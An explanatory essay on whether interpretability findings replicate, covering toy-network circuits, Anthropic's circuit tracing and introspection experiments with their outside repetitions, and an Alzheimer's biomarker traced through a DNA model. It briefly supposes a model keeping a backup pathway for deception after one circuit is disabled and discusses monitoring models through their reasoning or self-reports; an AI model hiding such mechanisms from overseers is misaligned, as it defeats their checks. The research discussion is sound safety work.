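A network could calculate *a* OR *b* and *a* AND *b*, then output 1 when the OR is true and the AND is false. Or it could calculate "*a* only" and "*b* only", then output 1 when either is true. Both methods give the same outputs, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which one it uses.

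Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. They ran every possible circuit alone, with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer on every input. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in those 85 circuits as logic gates, and found 45,543 consistent readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

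They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could implement them. To test a possible match, they intervened on both the algorithm and the network, changing an intermediate value in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network, then checked whether the two outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

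These totals probably overstate how confused a working researcher would be. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a different explanation. Their search also didn't require circuits to be minimal, so a perfect circuit is counted again if it has a useless extra connection. But they report that choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. The totals are easier to dismiss than the fact that two different algorithms both agreed with the same network under intervention.

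It's unclear how the problem changes with scale. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations their circuit search found rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained networks to compute several logic functions at once, the number fell, at least up to four functions. Large language models are much larger than these networks and also compute many more functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears has to show why.

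*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same data. Sometimes the method allows too many kinds of explanation, and researchers can restrict what they accept, for example by requiring explanations to be minimal. In other cases the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour. Researchers then need more targeted interventions, because a stricter definition of an explanation won't show which mechanism is active on a given input.

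### Two explanations of how networks combine shuffles

Researchers have published incompatible explanations of the same network. They concern networks with a single hidden layer, trained to do multiplication in group theory, which can be illustrated by shuffling five cards. There are 120 possible shuffles, and doing one after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Given two shuffles, the networks had to name that single shuffle.

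Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network combines two shuffles by multiplying matrices. Each shuffle can be represented by a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and gives the highest score to the shuffle whose matrix matches the product. Just two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits. Ablating the parts they had identified as important destroyed the network's performance, while ablating the parts they had identified as noise did no harm.

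In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same setup but reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that put card 1 in position 5. Each such neuron is active only when the result is *not* in its set, so the network can find the answer by elimination. More than 99% of neurons in 228 networks fitted this pattern at least partly. Removing the neurons that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on five cards. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in a trivial case with single numbers, and argued that most of the earlier evidence was equally consistent with cosets.

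They also tested their account by intervening in the network, and it correctly predicted which interventions would break it. Each neuron adds a signal from the first shuffle to a signal from the second, and the two should cancel when the result is in the neuron's set. For example, reversing the sign of one signal should therefore ruin the network, while reversing both should have no effect.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then repeated the interventions on networks that could not be using cosets. These networks did addition on a clock with 53 hours, a task that has no useful cosets because 53 is prime.

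| Intervention | Accuracy on card shuffles | Accuracy on clock addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Reverse the first signal | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signals | 100% | 99.69% |
| Exchange the two signals | 1% | 3.85% |
| Replace each neuron's negative totals with positive ones | 100% | 99.88% |

The last intervention also reduced the network's error measure in both cases. Stander and colleagues had cited this improvement as something the matrix account did not predict, but the improvement evidently doesn't require cosets. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, so they were real tests, but they were poor evidence for it because networks with a different mechanism gave the same results.

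Wu and colleagues found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons, and that all the networks they examined had the properties each team reported. But neither team had explained in enough detail how the neurons combine to give the answer. In the new account, the network stores a small set of arrows, and the matrices from the first account move these arrows onto one another. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of arrows. This also explained why networks in the earlier data learned one set of four-by-four tables much more often than another set of the same size. The common set needs at least 5 arrows and therefore 25 neurons, while the rare set needs at least 10 arrows and 100 neurons.

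The researchers' main test was to turn each explanation into a mathematical guarantee of the network's accuracy. They built an idealised network that followed the explanation exactly and calculated the margin by which it favoured the correct answer over the alternatives. They then calculated the largest possible difference between the idealised network and the real one. Wherever the margin was larger than that difference, the real network had to be right. If an explanation captures what a network does, this method should prove the network's accuracy faster than trying every input.

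Across 100 networks, the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. For roughly half the networks it guaranteed nothing, and Wu and colleagues say they don't fully understand those networks. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from a failed guarantee, since their translation of the coset explanation into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

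The dispute, which concerns networks with one hidden layer and 14,400 possible inputs, is therefore only partly settled. Both original papers had passed peer review. Lan and colleagues use the case to argue that researchers need an organised way to keep reviewing interpretability results after publication.

### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

The shuffling networks were toy models, but ordinary language models show a similar gap between evidence and explanation. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Researchers often say that a head performs some role if removing it harms a behaviour, a probe can read relevant information from it, and restoring its activation undoes the harm. Quirke added a harder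 requirement, that if a head carries the instruction to add, moving its activation into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

In one case, early evidence looked good for a claim about how a model called Qwen does sums with clock times. Removing five heads typically made the right answer about 6.5 times less likely, but changed its likelihood by a factor of at most 1.6 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the most important head's activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. A probe could also read information about the task from the selected heads.

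Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt. This made the answer that addition would give about 3.4 times as likely, but an activation from another subtraction prompt made it about 3.8 times as likely. The head was carrying something general about the prompt, and the experiment had not transferred addition, though the first result alone could easily have passed for success.

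The study reports eight results for heads or groups of heads that met all three of the usual requirements, but none passed the transfer test. Quirke cautions that the transfer method may not be sensitive enough. It did work in two easier settings, where it added a known task signal to a prompt that left the task open and overrode an instruction in one of three small networks trained for the purpose. Neither setting shows that the method could detect a transferable instruction in an attention head of a full-sized model. The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

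A head that fails this test may still be necessary for the model's output on the original prompt. The failure counts against the stronger claim that the head selects which operation the model performs.

### When a useful explanation is enough

One reply to these problems is that an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one if people can use it to predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues note that defenders of one patching method answered criticism from Makelov and colleagues this way. The defenders argued that even if the method sometimes worked through a dormant pathway, its explanations still predicted behaviour and allowed researchers to manipulate it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar view and treats an explanation as a simplified model that should answer a stated set of questions.

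This reply is good enough when someone has said what the explanation is for and tested it for that purpose. If a developer wants to make a model less rude, and editing a direction reduces rudeness on new prompts without harming other behaviour, it doesn't matter much whether the model normally uses that direction. When Wu and colleagues prove that a network is at least 95% accurate, the guarantee also holds even if someone later describes the neurons differently.

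A circuit's usefulness for predicting and steering behavior is not enough evidence when the claim depends on there being no other mechanism. Suppose a company disables a circuit for deception and concludes that its model can no longer deceive. If the model has a backup pathway, that conclusion is false, even if the circuit was useful for predicting and steering deception in the company's tests.

The same problem arises when people rely on an explanation in situations where nobody has tested it. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics because the two predict the same result for every experiment. The 85 circuits in the XOR network, however, are only known to agree on the inputs that Méloux and colleagues tried. They could give different answers if an input were 0.5 or if a neuron failed.

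## Repeating a lab's result outside the lab

Wu and colleagues could check two other teams' explanations of the card-shuffling networks because anyone can train such a network. Anthropic's best-known claims about mechanisms are harder to check because they concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights the company keeps private. Anthropic published these claims in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding mechanisms, and Lindsey and colleagues apply it to Haiku in the other paper.

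### How circuit tracing works

Single neurons are hard to interpret, so circuit tracing starts with a substitute model whose parts are easier to understand, and returns to the real model at the end.

1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the MLP layers. It converts the activations entering each layer into a few active features, then uses those features to predict the output of that MLP layer and every later one.
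2. They run the real model on one prompt and record where the substitute's predictions are wrong. They add the errors back as unexplained "error nodes". They also copy the real model's attention patterns without trying to explain them.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and draw the contributions as arrows. This is the attribution graph. A program prunes about nine in ten of its nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
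4. They read a hypothesis off the graph.
5. They test the hypothesis by changing those features in the original model.

In symbols, the substitute predicts the output of MLP layer *l* as

*ŷ*(*l*) = Σ *D*(*k*→*l*) *a*(*k*), summed over every layer *k* up to and including *l*

where *a*(*k*) lists how active each feature is at layer *k*, and *D*(*k*→*l*) converts those activities into contributions to layer *l*. An arrow's value is the activity of the earlier feature multiplied by a weight, and the arrows arriving at a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 4 from "Texas" features, 3 from "say a capital" features, 1 directly from "Dallas" and 2 from error nodes. Its input is 10, and a fifth of that has no explanation.

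After step 2, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way. Any such evidence has to come from step 5.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contained two routes to this answer. One identifies the state as Texas and then finds the capital of Texas, and the other is a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin.

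Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by setting groups of features in Haiku to negative multiples of their normal activity. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features instead made the model name things that aren't capitals.

They then traced the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect Sacramento, so the result could easily have contradicted the two-step account. The test doesn't show how much each route normally contributes to the answer. Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, mostly when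 the replacement wasn't a US state.

Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse". They usually changed several features at once and checked whether the effects went in the right direction. They also tended to try several layers and use the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result easier to get. But it's hard to see how picking the best layer would have produced the capital of California in particular.

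### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic trained substitutes for Haiku and for a small 18-layer research model. The two papers report several measures of how well the method works.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected substitute has the same top next token as the 18-layer model | 50% of prompts |
| Average reconstruction error, 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Average reconstruction error, Haiku | 21.7% |
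| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it | 0.72 |
| Cosine similarity between an intervention's effects in the corrected substitute and in the real model, one layer later | About 0.8 |
| Prompts on which the graph gave "satisfying insight" | About a quarter |

The 50% figure probably understates the match on ordinary text, since the test left out tokens the model predicted with more than 80% confidence. But it applies to the small model, and the reconstruction error for Haiku was nearly twice as large. The cosine similarity also fell as effects passed through more layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions. A claim that one feature activates another a layer or two later is therefore safer than a claim about a long chain of features.

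The last figure reflects the researchers' own judgement of what counts as "satisfying insight", so it isn't an accuracy rate. It does mean the published examples come from the minority of prompts where the method worked well. Lindsey and colleagues say this and describe their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without claiming to know how common those mechanisms are.

Many failures involve attention, which the method copies but doesn't explain. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continued with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" appeared earlier, but not how the model came to look it up. In another case, Haiku refused a scrambled-text request for malware, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

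The researchers mislabeled a feature even in arithmetic, where they could test it on every two-digit sum. Judging from text examples alone, they had thought it represented any sum ending in 5, but it represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be less reliable for vaguer subjects, such as refusals.

### What other groups rebuilt

In May 2025, participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme released Circuit Tracer, a free library that first worked with Google's Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote a separate library called Attribute, and Goodfire built its own version. In a later joint account of the results, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind say these efforts reproduced many of the original findings. By then, people had made more than 7,000 graphs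 on Neuronpedia.

The Dallas result is the clearest example. On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the graph for Gemma 2 2B showed a path from "Texas" features to "say Austin" features, as well as direct paths from Dallas to Austin. A different company trained this model, so the two-step route isn't unique to Haiku or to Anthropic's training. However, the joint account's only evidence here is a graph.

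There is stronger evidence for a finding about grammar. "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with "he was arrested" if the first clause ends after "file", or with "was discarded" if it ends after "changed". Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller found features in a small Llama model that track where clauses end, and altering those features changed how the model continued the sentence.

Goodfire chose a harder test, the greater-than task, because Hanna and others had already published a circuit for it in 2023. Goodfire gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna and others had found neurons that suppress numbers below the starting year and promote those above it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a substitute model with 589,824 features that matched GPT-2 small on 59% of tokens, in line with Anthropic's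 figure.

The features that Goodfire found were relevant to the task, but together they didn't form the same mechanism. One of the most influential mainly promoted numbers above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another affected the prediction only when the starting year was 1711. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

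Goodfire suggests that part of the difference comes from selecting features with a single prompt, and that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The joint account adds that training a transcoder to use few features at a time probably favours narrow features. The published circuit can't be treated as the correct answer either, because it failed all three of the strict tests by Shi and colleagues. Nobody has shown which of the two methods' differing results is closer to what GPT-2 does.

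The other disagreement is about how models do addition. The attribution graphs show lookup tables, while Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark describe a helix. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts partly overlap, because some of their features follow the repeating patterns that a helix would produce. Other features, such as one for answers beginning with 95, don't.

### How independent the repetitions were

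Repeating a result can expose an error only if the repetition doesn't contain the same error. The repetition can have the same people, software, model and incentives as the original, or differ in any of them.

| Check | People | Software | Model | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's interventions | Original team | Original | Haiku | Anthropic's own method |
| Circuit Tracer | Anthropic Fellows | New code | Small open models | Linked to Anthropic |
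| Attribute | EleutherAI | New code | Open models | Non-profit, but building the same tool |
| Greater-than study | Goodfire | New code, with Anthropic's graph viewer | GPT-2 small | Sells interpretability |
| Helix study | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Different method | Other models | Has its own rival account |

The joint account isn't an independent assessment of the method. Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, who were first authors on the two original papers, are also the first two authors on the joint account. Original authors can help repeat a result because they know which details matter, but they also have a reputation to protect. The joint account does openly report the method's weaknesses, including that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits. Hanna is a co-author too, so the comparison on the greater-than task included someone from the team behind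 the circuit it cast doubt on.

Rewriting the code protects against bugs, but not against a flaw in the method. Every row except the last relies on transcoders, and the choice of transcoder can change a graph considerably. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer version with a simpler one that treats each layer separately. The simpler version produced a seven-step path of "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into the first layer. The number of steps in a graph therefore depends partly on the transcoder. Because Kantamneni and Tegmark's study didn't use transcoders, it is more informative than another graph would have been, even though its findings disagreed with the lab's.

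### Asking a model about an injected concept

A later Anthropic experiment has had more outside scrutiny, probably because it is much easier to repeat, requiring only steering and a prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Claude models could report on changes to their own activations.

For each of 50 words, such as "bread", he computed a concept direction by recording a model's activations on a request to talk about the word and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the direction to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes and then named the concept.

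At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Without an injection, the standard Claude models gave no false positives in 100 trials. Steering towards "bread" makes a model more likely to mention bread anyway, so the correct names are not very surprising, but the "yes" needs more explanation. Lindsey checked that the injections didn't also make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was no. He called the ability "highly unreliable" and said he had not directly shown that the model represents its own state as a state.

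Several researchers then tried the experiment on open-weight models:

- Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts on two of the largest open models.
- Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B.
- Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected the concept into an earlier part of the conversation and stopped before asking about it.
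- An independent researcher reported a failure in *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*.

| Study | Model | Said yes after an injection | Also named the concept | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | – | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |
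| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3%, or 39.9% with an explanatory document | Separate test | 0.2%, or 0.8% with the document |
| *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* | Llama 3.1 405B | – | 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 |

These rates aren't directly comparable. The ranges for Lederman and Mahowald run from the worst layer to the best and leave out incoherent responses, which strong steering often produces. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured the probability of "yes" as the next token instead of counting answers. Zero false positives in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%, which is still far below 53.9%.

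The two results for Llama 3.1 405B may not conflict, because the failed attempt seems to have tested layers where the model rarely detects injected concepts. The independent researcher injected concepts at layers 70, 84, 90 and 100 of the model's 126. Lederman and Mahowald found the highest rates at layer 30. At layer 70 the model answered yes only 4.3% of the time, and at layer 80 it answered yes and named the concept only 0.7% of the time. The failed attempt also used only two concepts and a compressed version of the model, and the researcher lists both as reasons the result could be wrong. It therefore only weakly supports the researcher's tentative conclusion that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular training.

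### What the repetitions changed

The basic effect has held up in several open models, where an injection makes "yes" a more likely answer to this question and false positives are rare. Macar and colleagues also found that Gemma, before its chat training, answered "yes" about 40% of the time with or without an injection, which agrees with Lindsey's finding that models without chat training fail the test.

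The outside work weakened the idea that models can read the content of an injected thought. When Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever Lederman and Mahowald had injected. In another experiment, placing the injected word in the model's earlier reply raised correct naming much more than detection. They conclude that something in these models detects an anomaly without identifying it, and that steering accounts for the correct names. Anyone hoping to monitor a model by asking about its thoughts would also need it to report their content correctly.

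Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report the best evidence on the other side. After they stopped steering it, their model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. It was right 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". These figures come from the most successful of 24 prompts. Lederman and Mahowald object that the earlier steering might simply have left some concepts more probable.

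Even the "yes" answers may have a simpler explanation than introspection. *Introspection or entropy?* repeated the experiment on 14 open models and measured the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no". Injections tended to shrink the gap on any question, including whether the Earth is flat. Counting answers can miss this because the model may still almost always say "no". For example, if the logit for "yes" rises from 10 below the logit for "no" to 5 below, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" rises only from about 0.005% to 0.7%. Averaged over all the models, injections shifted the gap no more for the question about injected thoughts than for factual questions.

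That average combines large differences in both directions across models. It also covers every depth and strength tested, while Lindsey's effect was concentrated around one layer. A member of Pearson-Vogel's team replied that their experiment avoids part of the problem because the steering is off when the model answers. Lederman and Mahowald's controls point to a middle position. At one promising setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Those rates are worryingly high but lower than the rate for the real question at the same layer.

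*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections and asks what that detection involves. A model might represent its own state, or it might just detect irregularities and report them. A higher success rate wouldn't show which is happening. Another team trained a Qwen model to detect steering 95.5% of the time with no false positives, but the training may have created a new mechanism.

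These studies are more independent of Anthropic than the circuit-tracing work, except for *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, whose team included Anthropic staff and members of its Fellows programme. Lederman and Mahowald's study and the failed attempt still used Anthropic's Claude models to grade the answers, as Lindsey's had. If Claude models are too generous or too strict about what counts as naming a concept, all three studies could share the error.

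### What closed weights put out of reach

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat either experiment on the model it was about. Lindsey and colleagues claim that Haiku plans its rhymes. They found features for "rabbit" active before Haiku began the line that ended with that word, and changing such features changed the ending. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined. An outsider can ask Haiku for couplets and study Anthropic's interactive graphs, but can't suppress the "rabbit" features or find out what happened in the other half of the poems.

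Open models only partly fill the gap. Gemma 2 2B shows the same two-step route as Haiku, which makes the original claim more believable. But if it had not, Anthropic could reasonably have replied that a small model works differently. According to the joint account, the mechanisms found so far in small models are often less "exciting" than Haiku's, so outsiders have the least chance of testing the most striking claims.

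The same problem limits the debate about introspection. *Introspection or entropy?* includes a test that injects a concept into a model, then asks about either that concept or a different one. None of the 14 open models answered yes significantly more often when the concepts matched. Discussing the failed Llama experiment, its author called this the decisive test for Claude but noted that only someone at Anthropic could run it. Anthropic could do so without releasing any weights, ideally after agreeing with the critics on the prompts and the criteria for passing.

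Storage is a further obstacle, even for open models. Storing the activations from every layer of a Llama model with one billion weights, for a billion tokens of text, takes more than 130 terabytes. This is one reason it helps that the joint account's authors released transcoders they had already trained.

### Groups that repeat safety research

Academic researchers get little credit for repeating other people's work, and companies have little reason to publish their own attempts. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* proposes a team that would do this full-time. The team would choose papers by their influence, how much other research depends on them, how likely they are to fail replication, the cost of repeating them and how recent they are. It would first rebuild each experiment from the paper's description, then look for missing baselines or effects that appear in only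 one family of models.

The plan also guards against the opposite bias. Its author argues that a team told to find bad papers will find them, so a failed attempt to repeat a result deserves as much suspicion as the original result. The team would contact the original authors when something didn't work, and publish those authors' comments if the two sides still disagreed. The plan's author expects most papers to hold up with at most a couple of minor problems.

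Outside replication seems to be the plan behind Second Look Research, which ran a fellowship in summer 2026 for repeating AI safety experiments. Google researchers had tested whether a model's written reasoning is useful for monitoring it, and one of the group's early tests found that their results still held for newer models such as GPT-5.5. The group also ran into incomplete code, settings that differed from those in the paper, and papers with no public code. It now wants to rerun selected experiments whenever a major model comes out, at a cost of up to about $5,000 per paper.

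Reruns of this kind work for experiments that need only prompts and answers, but an outside group still can't inject a concept into Claude. Some experiments also get harder to repeat over time, because descriptions of them end up in later models' training data. A model trained after October 2025 may have learned from such descriptions what a successful answer about an injected thought sounds like.

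## Judging a biomarker for Alzheimer's disease found inside a model

As with Haiku, outsiders can't inspect the data used to train Pleiades, which *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes as proprietary. But they don't need the model to test the main claim of *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which Goodfire wrote with Prima Mente in January 2026, because that claim is about the lengths of DNA fragments in people's blood.

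### Why fragment length carries information

When cells die, enzymes cut up their DNA, and some of the pieces end up in the blood. Biologists call these pieces cell-free DNA. Half of them disappear within about 15 to 30 minutes, so a blood sample mostly reflects recent cell death.

The lengths of the pieces depend on how the cell packed its DNA. DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and enzymes cut most easily between the spools. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*, about 147 letters of DNA wrap around the core of a spool and a linking protein holds about 20 more, so the most common length is around 167. Tumours tend to release shorter pieces, and researchers already use fragment length to look for cancer.

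Fragments also carry methylation, small chemical tags on the DNA whose patterns differ between cell types. These patterns can identify DNA in the blood that came from neurons. Earlier Alzheimer's research had concentrated on methylation, so Goodfire expected Pleiades to detect the disease mainly from these tags.

### From Pleiades to 11 measurements

The largest version of Pleiades has 7 billion weights. Prima Mente trained it first to predict the next token and then to reconstruct sequences, using 1.9 trillion tokens that each represent a DNA letter or a methyl tag.

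To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente used more than 30 billion DNA fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had been clinically diagnosed with the disease, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. Prima Mente kept only fragments from regions where methylation differs between relevant cell types. A second network combined Pleiades's activations for these fragments into a summary of each region, then combined the summaries into a prediction for each person. The trade publication GEN reports a success rate of 89% for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, or 97% when the system is combined with protein markers.

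Goodfire then studied how the system made its predictions:

1. **Probes.** Simple classifiers could read a fragment's length and methylation accurately from the last layer of Pleiades. They recovered less about where in the genome the fragment came from.
2. **A sparse autoencoder.** Goodfire trained an SAE on the same layer to split the activations into features.
3. **Gradient attribution.** This method estimates a feature's contribution from how sensitively the output responds to small changes in it. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.
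4. **A simple classifier.** Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements. It selected 11 of them and combined them using logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability.

To choose the 11 measurements, Goodfire redrew its training group 100 times, picking people at random and allowing repeats. It kept the measurements that its selection procedure chose in at least 90 draws. This removes measurements that depend on one or two unusual people. It protects less against a coincidence across the whole group, because every draw comes from the same 81 people, and there were about 30 candidate measurements per person. Performance on the training group is therefore weak evidence, and the result depends heavily on the second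 group Goodfire tested, 25 people from a cohort called OPTIMA.

Goodfire ran the same selection procedure on measures of methylation and on estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

| Measurements used | AUROC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
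| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

### What 25 people can show

AUROC is the share of patient–control pairs in which the patient gets the higher score. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's and 13 did not, there were 156 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 means the classifier ordered about 122 of them correctly. But the pairs aren't independent, because each person appears in 12 or 13 of them. If one patient's score dropped from the highest to the lowest, 13 pairs would flip and the AUROC would fall by about 0.08.

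The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, takes this into account. With *m* patients, *n* controls and an AUROC of *A*, the standard error is the square root of:

[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*1 − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*2 − *A*²)] / *mn*

*Q*1 is the chance that two random patients both outscore the same control, which the formula approximates as *A*/(2 − *A*). *Q*2 is the chance that one patient outscores two random controls, approximated as 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). For *A* = 0.78, *m* = 12 and *n* = 13, this gives:

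(0.172 + 11 × 0.031 + 12 × 0.075) / 156 ≈ 0.0091

The square root, about 0.095, is the standard error. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 0.59 to 0.97, close to the interval Goodfire reported. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so ten times as many people would make the interval about a third as wide.

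| People tested, half of them patients | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.095 | 0.59 to 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.69 to 0.87 |
| 250 | 0.029 | 0.72 to 0.84 |

The result is still better than guessing, since a classifier that gave people random scores would reach 0.78 or more in a group of 25 only about once in a hundred tries. So something the classifier learned from the first group probably carries over to the second, but the signal could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent. Intervals like these also don't account for uncertainty from the training group. They describe how the result might vary with a different 25 people, but training on a different 81 might have produced a different set of 11 measurements.

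### Comparing classifiers on the same people

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the types of biomarker other researchers had already proposed. The intervals for length and methylation overlap between 0.56 and 0.79, but this does not disprove Goodfire's conclusion, because intervals can overlap even when the difference between the classifiers is statistically significant.

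The comparison should use the difference in AUROC, 0.23, and its own standard error. Both classifiers scored the same 25 people, so some of their errors may coincide. For example, if a doctor had misdiagnosed one of the controls, both classifiers might lose points for giving that person a high score. Shared errors partly cancel when one AUROC is subtracted from the other. If *r* is the correlation between the errors in the two AUROCs, then:

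SE(difference)² = SE1² + SE2² − 2*r* × SE1 × SE2

The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.117 for methylation. If *r* is 0, the standard error of the difference is 0.15, and the gap of 0.23 is only 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If *r* is 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.11 and the gap is 2.1 standard errors, just over the threshold. Each person's scores are needed to tell which value of *r* is closer to the truth. With those scores, Goodfire could resample the 25 people thousands of times, recalculate both AUROCs each time, and report an interval for the difference. Its write-up gives an interval for each classifier but none for the difference.

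The gain from combining all three types of measurement is much less certain. An increase from 0.78 to 0.84 means getting about nine more pairs right out of 156.

The low scores also don't show that methylation is a poor biomarker, because its interval extends up to 0.79. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, a 2025 review, describes a study that used methylation to find DNA from neurons in blood and correctly identified every participant who had Alzheimer's. Methylation might have failed on OPTIMA because of the particular measures Goodfire used, or because there were only 81 people to learn from.

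### Three claims about length

The study supports three claims to different degrees.

| Claim | What Goodfire did | What would test it further |
|---|---|---|
| Pleiades encodes fragment length | Read length from its activations with probes | Run the same probes on a random network |
| The Alzheimer's predictions rely on length | Traced most of the performance to nine features that correlate with length | Remove the differences in length and see whether the predictions fail |
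| Length reflects the disease | Tested a simple classifier on 25 new people | Larger cohorts and laboratory experiments |

Goodfire's probes establish the first claim, but that claim is modest. A fragment's length is part of the input, and a network that reads DNA one token at a time almost inevitably carries some information about how many tokens it has read. Pleiades might represent length no better than a random network does.

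Goodfire also found that fragments of different lengths lie along a U-shaped curve in the activations, and that the curve bends distinctively near some biologically important lengths. Its write-up describes the curvature near 167 letters as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another. Either way, 167 letters is the most common fragment length in blood, which could explain the distinctive bend there without any link to Alzheimer's.

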